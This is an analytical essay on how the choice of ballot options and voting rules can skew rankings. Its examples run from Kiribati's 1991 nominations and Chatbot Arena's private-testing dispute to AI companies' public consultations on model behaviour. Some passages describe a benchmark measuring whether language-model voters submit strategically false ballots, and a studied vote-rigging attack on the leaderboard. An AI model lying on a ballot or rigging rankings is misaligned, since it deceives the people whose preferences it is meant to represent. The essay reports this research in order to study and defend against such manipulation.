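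The developer's main difficulty is still predicting how people would rank the options it adds. With plenty of preference data, it could train a model to predict this, and it could add several filler options in case some predictions are wrong. Computational hardness therefore gives participants very little protection against the developer. Keeping the developer from seeing preference data before it chooses the options on the ballot would probably protect them more.

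### Experiments with artificial voters

Voters in these simulations know every ballot. To test how much manipulation depends on this knowledge, Wesley Holliday, Alexander Kristoffersen and Eric Pacuit trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. They varied the size of the network, the voting rule and how much information the network had about the other voters. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with limited information, the Borda count was comparatively easy for the networks to manipulate and instant runoff comparatively difficult.

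Language models may soon vote for people or advise them how to vote. In *Habermolt*, AI representatives already rank statements on people's behalf. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed a benchmark to test whether such voters would lie and how well they would do it. The model is given its true ranking, the ballots of four other voters, the voting rule and the tie-breaking rule, and then submits a ballot. A program tries every ballot the model could have submitted to check whether a false one would have produced a result higher in the model's true ranking than an honest one.

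The benchmark has 600 elections with three to five options. In exactly half of them, the model can get a better result by submitting a false ballot. The main score is the discovery rate, the share of those 300 elections in which the model finds such a ballot. Another score is how often the model submits a false ballot when doing so could not help. Some prompts instruct the model to vote honestly, and others instruct it to get the best result it can, stress the civic value of honesty, or cast it as an expert in voting theory.

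The paper reports reference points for these scores but no results for language models. A voter who is always honest has a discovery rate of 0%, and one who checks every ballot has a rate of 100%. A voter who submits a random ballot finds a profitable lie 22% of the time overall, with rates of 12.8% under the Borda count and 21.7% under Copeland's rule.

The last two figures show that when a voter could gain by lying, a smaller share of the possible ballots would achieve this under Borda. That would slow down a voter who guesses, but not one who calculates. Unlike the simulations, the benchmark can't measure how often such opportunities arise, because it includes equal numbers of manipulable elections for each rule. The figures therefore don't establish that Borda is the safer rule.

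Five options have only 120 possible rankings, so an AI agent that can write and run a short program could check them all. For such an agent, a low discovery rate would more likely mean that it was reluctant to lie than that it couldn't find the lie. Comparing prompts may therefore be more informative than the overall score, since it could show whether asking for honesty is enough to stop an agent that knows how to cheat.

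## Elections and AI leaderboards in which entrants shaped the field

In real contests, people with a stake in the result often supply the candidates, whereas a program chooses them in the simulations. This happened in a 1991 vote in the parliament of Kiribati, a small Pacific state, and it happens on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by users' votes.

### Kiribati's presidential nominations in 1991

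Kiribati's voters choose their president from three or four candidates, all members of parliament. Until 2002, if too many members wanted to run, parliament picked four of them by a Borda count. Each member ranked four candidates, giving them 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. *Social Choice in the South Seas* (Reilly, 2002) describes the 1991 vote, relying on an earlier analysis by Howard Van Trease. The first president had served the maximum three terms, and four groups each put forward two people to replace him.

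| Candidate | Group | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teannaki | Government | 16 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 78 |
| Teiwaki | Waaki ae Boou | 12 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 69 |
| Boanareke | Government | 0 | 14 | 13 | 0 | 68 |
| Tinga | Waaki ae Boou | 0 | 11 | 13 | 4 | 63 |
| Tito | Opposition | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 53 |
| Bamatang | Opposition | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 32 |
| Teitiniman | Reitan Kiribati | 0 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 25 |
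| Tentoa | Reitan Kiribati | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 22 |

The government and Waaki ae Boou had agreed to give each other their lower rankings to keep out Tito, the popular leader of the opposition, and Tentoa, who led Reitan Kiribati. They succeeded, and all four of their candidates went through. Boanareke and Tinga, whom nobody had ranked first, then went home to their islands and didn't campaign. Together they got less than 10% of the national vote, and Teannaki became president.

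The extra candidates made this possible. If each group had put forward only its leader, the four leaders would have filled the four places. They would also have been nominated if only first-place votes had counted.

The totals show how disciplined the alliance was. Its two leaders received 28 of the 41 first-place votes. If the alliance had 28 members, they had 280 points to give, and its four candidates received 278. The other four candidates received 132 points, and the remaining 13 members had 130 to give, so the losing groups probably exchanged rankings too. They had too few votes for this to work, because 13 members could give Tito at most 52 points, while 28 could give each of four candidates an average of 70. Under this system, any alliance with more than about 62% of the members can take all four places.

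A Condorcet rule would probably have nominated the same people, because about two-thirds of the members seem to have ranked all four above Tito.

The evidence that the groups coordinated is good, but the totals don't show individual ballots, and nobody recorded members' true preferences. Nobody can know whether Tito would have beaten Teannaki in the national vote, either. Reilly calls any findings from these islands "necessarily impressionistic". He considers such tactics clearly feasible in a small committee but unlikely in a mass election, where many more people would have to coordinate. Nearby Nauru has elected its parliament by a variant of the Borda count since 1971. Reilly found no evidence of damaging strategic voting there, but he also found very little evidence against it.

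### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, opened in 2023. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site's operators turn these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers supply the candidates, as the groups did in Kiribati, but they don't count the votes.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on about two million of these contests, involving 243 models. They found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model under hidden names and then published a score only for the one they chose. In early 2025 they counted 27 such versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. A separate leaderboard for questions about images had 16 more from Meta. The researchers identified who had made each version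 by asking the models, so some attributions may be wrong. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the public leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made clear that the version of Llama 4 it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators denied favouring large companies and said that anyone could test as many versions as the system had room for. They also said that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that they had helped Cohere test nine such models in 2025.

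Even with equal access, a company that enters many models can distort a ranking in three ways, each of which needs a different remedy. The company may publish its luckiest entry, its extra entries may change how its rivals rank against each other, and its models may appear in more of the contests.

### Picking the luckiest entry

If a company enters several equally good versions of a model, some will score above their true level by chance, because each score depends on a sample of votes. With a standard error of $s$ points, the highest of ten scores is on average about $1.5s$ too high, the highest of 27 about $2s$ and the highest of 50 about $2.25s$.

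Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. They scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from testing more versions, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another.

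LMArena objected that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from the noise. LMArena estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which matches the calculation above if $s$ is 5. The identical copies had margins of about 20 points, which suggests that $s$ is about 10 and the gain is twice as large.

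The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes the stronger objection that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions. It argues that helping a company find its best model is part of a leaderboard's job. The note adds that any advantage from luck shrinks as new votes arrive. For example, about half remains once a model has received as many votes after its release as it did in testing.

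A Condorcet rule wouldn't prevent this, because it would count the same lucky votes. The operators could remove the advantage by counting only votes cast after a model's release. Singh and colleagues instead want them to publish the score of every version tested and to cap the number of versions, perhaps at three per company at a time.

### Entering near-copies

Extra entries can change the ranking even if no entrant is lucky. Berker and colleagues say a company could easily enter a second, slightly different version of its model in Chatbot Arena.

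Such an entry can act as a filler option. If model B loses narrowly to a rival, A, B's developer can enter C, a slightly worse model in the same style. B may then overtake A by beating C more often than A does. Under a Condorcet rule, A would still win as long as it beat both B and C.

Singh and colleagues don't report a case in which near-copies changed the order of other models. Such a case would be hard to notice, because an entry can affect the scores without being visible. Arena's operators explain in the *Leaderboard Changelog* that they count contests against models the leaderboard no longer shows.

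### Being sampled more often

The operators also decide how often each model appears. Singh and colleagues found that on some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, while no model from Reka, a small company, ever exceeded 3.3%. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

Companies whose models appear more often get more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. LMArena put the share of open models at 40.9%, mostly because it defined them more broadly. Singh and colleagues attribute another 29.7% to models that have public weights but aren't fully open-source, which brings their total for open models to 38.6%.

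To measure how much leaderboard data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model. The version trained without the data beat a rival model on 23.5% of test prompts, while the version trained on a mix containing 70% leaderboard data won on 49.9%. The score on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the model had improved on the kind of prompt that the leaderboard's users write without improving overall. LMArena pointed out that the experiment used 500 fixed prompts and that another AI model judged the answers, so the result may not carry over to the live leaderboard.

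Unequal sampling can also affect the scores directly. When users have different tastes, or prompts change over time, a model's score depends on which opponents it meets. If the Bradley–Terry formula described users perfectly, extra contests would make the score more precise without raising it. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the operators had officially retired only 47. In a simulation with four models, users switched to a different kind of task halfway through, and withdrawing one model at that point changed the final order.

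In July 2025 the operators began to give less weight to votes on pairs of models that are compared often. If every pair then has equal weight, a company no longer improves its score by having its models appear more often. The change does not address near-copies, because each new entry adds its own pairs.

A Condorcet rule would also solve the problem of unequal weight, because a majority counts the same whether 500 or 5,000 people vote on a pair. But it needs enough votes on every pair. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used a public record of about 1.7 million votes on 129 models. Spread evenly, those votes would come to about 206 per pair, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so many majorities between closely matched models would be unreliable. Neither remedy would remove the extra training data.

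### What the operators changed

The operators have revised their rules several times since the dispute. The main changes appear in LMArena's May 2025 policy, the changelog, and Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

| Date | Change | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | If a company tests more than ten versions at once, the published score is "provisional" until the model has 2,000 new votes | Luck |
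| June 2025 | A public list records retired models | Unannounced removals |
| July 2025 | Votes on frequent contests have less weight | Unequal sampling |
| September 2025 | Any model tested under a hidden name has a "preliminary" score until it has enough new votes | Luck |
| By April 2026 | A company that shows a model early must confirm in writing that it will release the same one | Specially customised entries |

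These changes address much of the criticism, but not selective publication. As of October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets companies test any number of hidden versions, receive the results privately and withdraw any version before its release. The operators also promised in May 2025 to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard, but the 2026 policies commit them to only "a fraction of the data".

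### Vote rigging

Voters can try to change the ranking too. Min and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that moving a model up one place would take more than 10,000 votes near the bottom of the table and more than 20,000 near the top. That estimate is for a cheat who influences only the contests involving the favoured model, about 1% of the total. Min and colleagues found that a few hundred votes can be enough if the cheat also votes strategically in the other contests. This works, as burying does, because a model can rise when its rivals lose to other models.

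Min and colleagues ran these attacks on a copy of past votes, not on the live site, and had warned the operators in September 2024. They showed that the leaderboard was vulnerable, but not that anyone had rigged it.

The attack depends on knowing which models wrote the answers, so hiding their names is an important defence. The operators discard votes from conversations in which users try to make a model identify itself, which are less than 4% of the total. They also screen out bots, limit daily votes per internet address and, since September 2025, remove votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. Min and colleagues tested several defences and concluded that stronger ones were needed, but their study predates the newest filters.

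Under a Condorcet rule, false votes about other models could make the favoured model win only by creating a cycle, as in the earlier examples of burying.

### What one ranking hides

Even an honest and accurate leaderboard can serve a large group badly. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary sets of users who judge six models, a to f. In the first set, 60% rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in exactly the reverse order. The second set has ten equal groups with more varied rankings. In both sets, the model earlier in the alphabet wins every pairwise comparison by 60% to 40%.

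The leaderboard therefore ranks the models from a to f in both cases. In the first case, the top three models are the three that 40% of users like least, while in the second they include every user's favourite. Any rule that uses only the percentages for each pair, including minimax and the Borda count, gives the same result in both cases. To distinguish them, the operators would have to look at several answers from the same person.

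Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test called local stability. A list of the top $k$ models fails if more than $1/k$ of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. In the first case, 40% prefer f to all of the top three, above the limit of a third. Kiribati's four nominees probably also fail. Ten of the 41 members ranked Tito first, and if Tentoa's three supporters also preferred Tito to all four nominees, the total is 13 members, or 32%, above the limit of 25%.

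The researchers also designed a method that asks each user about more pairs and produces a fairer list. It guarantees a share of users no higher than about $16/k$ for a list of $k$ models, which is no guarantee at all if the list has 16 models or fewer. In experiments based on LMArena data, the method did much better than its guarantee, while the standard ranking sometimes failed the test.

### Why training data are harder to check

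Singh and colleagues could detect private testing because the hidden models were answering questions on a public website, and Cohere had a commercial reason to look for them. The leaderboard's operators could then publish their own figures in reply. A developer collecting comparisons for training usually supplies all the responses itself, so there is no losing competitor to complain, and outsiders can't see which responses it generated and left out. The absence of similar findings about training data is therefore weak evidence that developers don't shape the options.

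Every company on a leaderboard wants to come first, but a developer comparing several chatbot behaviours may not mind which one wins, and may only want to know what users like.

A developer that does have a favourite can use the same trick of publishing the luckiest result. Suppose 48% of the public prefer behaviour A to behaviour B, and the developer wants A. A survey of 400 people has about a 20% chance of showing a majority for A. If the developer runs ten such surveys, the chance that at least one shows a majority for A is about 90%. This works even if every participant answers honestly and the ballot has only two options.

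## Public consultations on AI behaviour and who wrote the options

Unlike a leaderboard, where rival companies supply the entrants, a public consultation on AI behaviour is usually controlled by the developer, who writes the questions and the possible answers and then decides what to do with the results. OpenAI, Anthropic and academic researchers have run several such consultations, and each left a different part of this work to participants. The published accounts contain no evidence that anyone chose the options to get a particular result. But options can also skew a result by accident, and a design that allows this usually allows deliberate manipulation too.

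### OpenAI's 2025 consultation

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes how the company compared the Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people from 19 countries. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all of them could read English.

The participants, who didn't read the Model Spec, each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, for which the best answer might be a matter of opinion. They ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI generated three of the responses to cover different realistic opinions about how best to answer, and the fourth came from its own model, GPT-4o.

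OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same four responses by applying the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The company looked for changes to the Model Spec that would close the largest gaps. In one method, a model proposed changes and kept those that made the ranker agree more closely with the participants. In another, a researcher read the answers and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

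OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that the rankings couldn't show, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected the rest. It did not check the final proposals with the participants.

Whether this is fair to participants depends on what their answers are for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for people who judge a model's responses. They may extend the designers' judgment, provide independent evidence, or have authority to decide on behalf of the wider population. OpenAI used the answers as evidence. A company that does this can reasonably overrule participants, but it learns less if the ballot leaves out what they want. If participants are supposed to have authority, a developer that writes the ballot has already limited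 what they can decide.

OpenAI acknowledges that "the prompts we pre-selected for input shaped the feedback". It also notes that participants judged each difference separately, without weighing one principle against another.

### What 80% agreement means

Four responses make six pairs. Suppose "agreement" means the share of those pairs that a participant and the ranker put in the same order. A ranker that ordered the responses at random would score 50% on average, and 80% would mean agreement on nearly five of the six pairs.

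This figure depends heavily on how easy the options are to rank. For example, participants and the ranker might agree only by chance on the disputed responses, but all put the same other responses at the bottom in the same order.

| Disputed responses | Responses everyone puts at the bottom | Pairs with certain agreement | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 of 6 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 of 6 | 75% |
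| 2 | 2 | 5 of 6 | 92% |

A specification could therefore score 92% without reflecting people's views on the only question that divided them. OpenAI tried to cover realistic opinions, which makes such easy ballots less likely, and it released its data, so outsiders can look for them.

Leaving out an option can raise the figure too. In the chatbot example, three people rank the answers neutral, hedged, blunt, and two rank them hedged, blunt, neutral. Suppose the company's specification ranks hedged first, blunt second and neutral last. If the ballot contains only the hedged and blunt answers, all five participants agree with the specification. If the ballot also includes the neutral answer, they agree with the specification on only 9 of 15 pairwise judgments, or 60%.

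The choice of prompts also affects the average. Suppose agreement is 60% on political prompts and 90% on everything else. A consultation's average will be 80% if a third of its prompts are political and 70% if two-thirds are.

Even on a fair ballot, a reader needs to know how often participants agreed with one another to interpret the 80% figure. If people split 80–20 on every pair and the ranker always sides with the majority, the result is 80% and no specification could do better. The result is also 80% if people are unanimous on every pair and the ranker gets a fifth of them wrong, but then the specification contradicts everyone on those pairs.

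The ranker is another source of doubt. OpenAI says the ranker was previously trained on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec. It might have agreed with participants fairly often whatever the Model Spec said. Running the same model without the Model Spec, or with a deliberately different one, would show how much of the agreement comes from the document.

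A company that revises its rules to increase agreement is also choosing a voting rule. If it measures agreement by counting the pairs of responses that its ranking and each participant's ranking put in the same order, the best ranking in the chatbot example is neutral, hedged, blunt, which matches 11 of the 15 judgments. This method, Kemeny's rule, is a Condorcet rule because moving a Condorcet winner up to first place always gains more matching judgments than it loses. If the company instead measures the distance between each response's place in its ranking and that response's place on each participant's list, and squares the distances, the best ranking orders responses by their average position. This is the Borda count, which puts the hedged answer first.

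### Criteria that participants wrote

In January 2026, OpenAI released more data from the same consultation. Participants had also judged criteria for a good response to each prompt (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). They rated six ready-made criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could write and rate their own. For a prompt asking whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, for example, the average rating was positive for citing real-world trials and negative for hinting that poorer people are lazy.

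The researchers used language models to remove criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or impossible to apply. That left 986 prompts with an average of 15.4 criteria each, so participants must have written more than half of the criteria. People who write their own criteria can ask for something that none of the four responses contains.

But the other participants never saw these additions, which made them more like comments than options on a ballot. Only the person who wrote an addition rated it, so if someone wanted the model to mention religious context, we can't tell from the data whether anyone else did.

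They could still have a large effect on the results. In the full version of the dataset, a response's score on a prompt is proportional to

$$\sum_c \bar r_c\, n_c^{1/4}$$

where the sum covers the criteria it satisfies, $\bar r_c$ is the average rating of criterion $c$, and $n_c$ is the number of people who rated it. A ready-made criterion that 16 people rate at an average of 5 contributes 10 points. One person who writes a criterion and rates it 10 also contributes 10 points. Someone who expressed the same wish in three different ways could contribute 30.

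A shorter version, CoVal-core, merges overlapping criteria and keeps up to four highly rated ones per prompt that don't conflict. Merging prevents people from gaining by repeating themselves, but language models and human reviewers decide which criteria count as the same. Hitzig and colleagues warn that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views among participants.

To test the scores, the researchers asked 982 people to rank new sets of three responses. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response in a pair a little over 60% of the time. The researchers also combined everyone's rankings by average position, which is a Borda count. The scores looked considerably more accurate against this group ranking, matching its order on about 75% of pairs.

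The criteria also show the limits of the 80% figure. According to Hitzig and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 models generally satisfied about two of the four core criteria. Both results can hold because the 80% figure concerned the order of four fixed responses, and the best of those four could still lack half of what people asked for.

The two accounts differ on how the four responses were chosen. In August, OpenAI described three responses written to cover a range of opinions and one from GPT-4o. In January, Hitzig and colleagues wrote that a model generated a range of viewpoints and matching responses, and that they selected four of the responses at random. A random draw prevents anyone from choosing convenient responses by hand, whereas reserving a place for GPT-4o ensures that the company's existing answer is on every ballot.

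### Principles that participants wrote

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an outside organisation, let participants write options for one another. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), the two organisations recruited 1,002 US adults to help draft principles for training a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After voting on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, they could add their own.

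The researchers started with 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. Participants submitted 1,127 more, but only 275 statements remained after moderation. Using criteria set in advance, the researchers removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, and reworded others so they could stay in.

Some of these decisions were substantive. The researchers excluded "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. That was reasonable for a chatbot of the time, but AI agents can now send messages, so the statement would describe a real choice today.

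Huang and colleagues think the starting statements made little difference, because only the first few voters were more likely to see them. That is a good argument about how people voted, but a weaker one about what they wrote. The researchers supplied the statements as examples after running trials without any, in which participants were often confused and made suggestions outside the scope. They didn't repeat the exercise with different examples. Still, the participants did more than echo Anthropic, since only about half of the concepts in the public's principles overlapped with the company's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

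To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers first used voting patterns to divide participants into groups with similar opinions, which produced two groups. They then scored each statement $s$ by multiplying its rates of agreement in each group $g$:

$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_g P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

This measure, group-aware consensus, makes it hard for a large group to impose a statement that a small one rejects. The researchers accepted statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own principles. The lowest accepted score was 0.723, which a statement could reach with just over 85% agreement in both groups, or with 100% in one and about 72% in the other.

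Someone can't exploit this rule by adding filler options, as they could with the Borda count, because votes on one statement don't count towards another. But votes on every statement help determine the groups. Suppose everyone in one half of the participants accepts a statement, as do 60% of the other half. If the groups divide along that line, the statement scores 0.60. If new statements change the groups so that 80% of each accepts it, it scores 0.64. Participants may also have a reason to lie. Only 95 ideas could succeed, so someone could help a borderline statement by falsely disagreeing with its competitors.

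The rule also leaves disputed questions unanswered. If 60% of each group wants a chatbot to stay neutral on politics, that principle scores only 0.36 and fails, and its opposite fails too. When a user asks for the chatbot's opinion, its response still depends on broader principles and the rest of its training, which the developer controls.

After choosing the statements, Huang and colleagues merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions for training. They then trained two models that differed only in whether they used the public's principles or Anthropic's. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested.

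### Options that software writes or describes

In the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, a language model writes the options. Participants write their opinions on a question, and the model drafts statements that the group might endorse. Participants then rank the drafts, and Schulze's rule combines the rankings. Participants can criticise the winning statement, and the model revises it.

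The Schulze method is a Condorcet rule and is independent of clones, so several drafts of the same position can't split its support. But participants can choose only among the model's drafts. If the model writes only compromises, no voting rule can select an uncompromising position, even one that most of the group holds. Participants can object in their criticisms, but the effect of those criticisms again depends on the model.

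In WeBuildAI, a 2019 project with a charity that distributes donated food, participants compared pairs of organisations that might receive a donation. Each participant had a model of their preferences, which ranked the possible recipients of each new donation. The Borda count then combined the rankings.

The options were the organisations available at the time, so nobody had to invent them. But an organisation with no chance of receiving a donation could still act as a filler option. The researchers also chose which features of an organisation the comparisons would mention, such as its distance from the donor.

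*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) proposes a method for resolving dilemmas such as those a self-driving car might face. Software learns a model of each voter from pairwise comparisons. When a dilemma arises, it predicts how all the voters would rank the available choices and applies a voting rule to those rankings. The possible situations are too numerous to list, so the designers describe them by features such as a passenger's age. If they leave out a feature that people care about, that feature can't directly affect the predictions.

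Kim, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) note in *Participatory Moral AI Is Not Neutral* that before anyone votes on moral dilemmas, developers choose which features to include, which voters to sample and how to frame the questions. A model that generates its own comparison data can also skew the ballot, even if no person selects the options.

The table compares the five exercises.

| Exercise | Who chose the topics | Who wrote the options | How people answered | Method of counting | Who had the last word |
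|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 consultation | OpenAI | OpenAI's models | Ranked four responses | Agreement with a model applying the Model Spec | OpenAI |
| CoVal | OpenAI | OpenAI supplied six criteria per prompt, and participants could add more | Rated criteria from −10 to 10 | Weighted sum of average ratings | OpenAI's researchers, for the core criteria |
| Collective Constitutional AI | The researchers, within broad limits | Mostly participants | Agreed, disagreed or passed | Product of agreement rates across groups | The researchers |
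| Habermas Machine | The researchers | A language model, using participants' opinions | Ranked and criticised statements | Schulze's rule | Participants, among the model's drafts |
| WeBuildAI | The researchers and the charity | Nobody, but the researchers chose the features | Compared pairs | Borda count | The charity's staff |

### Ways to reduce the developer's control

Open submission has the best evidence in its favour. In Collective Constitutional AI, it produced many principles that weren't in Anthropic's list, with little harm to the trained model. It also lets anyone fill gaps in the options by adding a popular answer that the developer left out, or a compromise between an extreme proposal and a bad status quo.

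For this to work, other participants must vote on the additions, as they did on Polis but not in CoVal. The developer must also explain what it removes. Huang and colleagues published their input data and the code they used to build the principles, which makes their choices easier to challenge.

Open submission works better with a Condorcet rule than with the Borda count, because under Borda participants could add filler options, much as the groups in Kiribati nominated extra candidates.

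Long lists are another difficulty, because the 275 statements make 37,675 pairs, far too many for anyone to compare. AI representatives could read the whole list for people, but people may not want them to. In an experiment described in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), 746 people helped set a budget for AI safety. They preferred discussing it directly with AI agents to having an agent represent them, but preferred a representative to giving their views to a single AI system that reasoned alone. The experiment did not test whether representatives would notice a missing option.

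An outside body could write the options instead. It would have less reason to favour the developer's preferred answer, provided the developer didn't choose its members or control its funding. But its choices would still affect the result. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) discusses websites that recommend parties or candidates by comparing their answers to policy questions with a voter's. Research on Smartvote, a Swiss site of this kind, found that seemingly small design choices can substantially change the recommendations. The people who write the questions also decide which political disagreements can affect the recommendations. None of the five exercises compared an outside body's ballot with a developer's, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

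**Published sampling rules** make some problems easier to detect. With the rules and the data, outsiders can recount the votes without a suspected filler option or with a different mix of topics. The developer should publish the rules before collecting any answers. A rule can be hard to reconstruct afterwards, as the two descriptions of how OpenAI's four responses reached the ballot show.

Published data can't show how participants would have ranked a response they never saw, but an outsider could write that response and estimate its ranking by scoring it with CoVal's criteria. In the follow-up study, the scores matched the group's order on about 75% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. But the new responses in that study were all rewrites of a response that participants had ranked first, so the scores might be less accurate for a completely different answer.

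Random selection prevents the developer from choosing convenient responses or pairs by hand, but it can't add anything to the pool it draws from. If one of ten generated responses is neutral, a random draw of four will include it 40% of the time, so neutral answers will appear fairly often across hundreds of prompts. If the model never generates a neutral answer, none will appear. Drawing pairs at random and giving less weight to near-duplicates have the same limitation.

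Developers could measure how the choice of options affects the results by running the same consultation with two sets of options. Half the participants, chosen at random, would judge options written by the developer, and the other half would judge options written by participants or an outside body. With 500 people answering the same question in each half, a gap of more than about six percentage points in support for a behaviour would be unlikely to arise by chance. This would require no more participants than OpenAI recruited in 2025.
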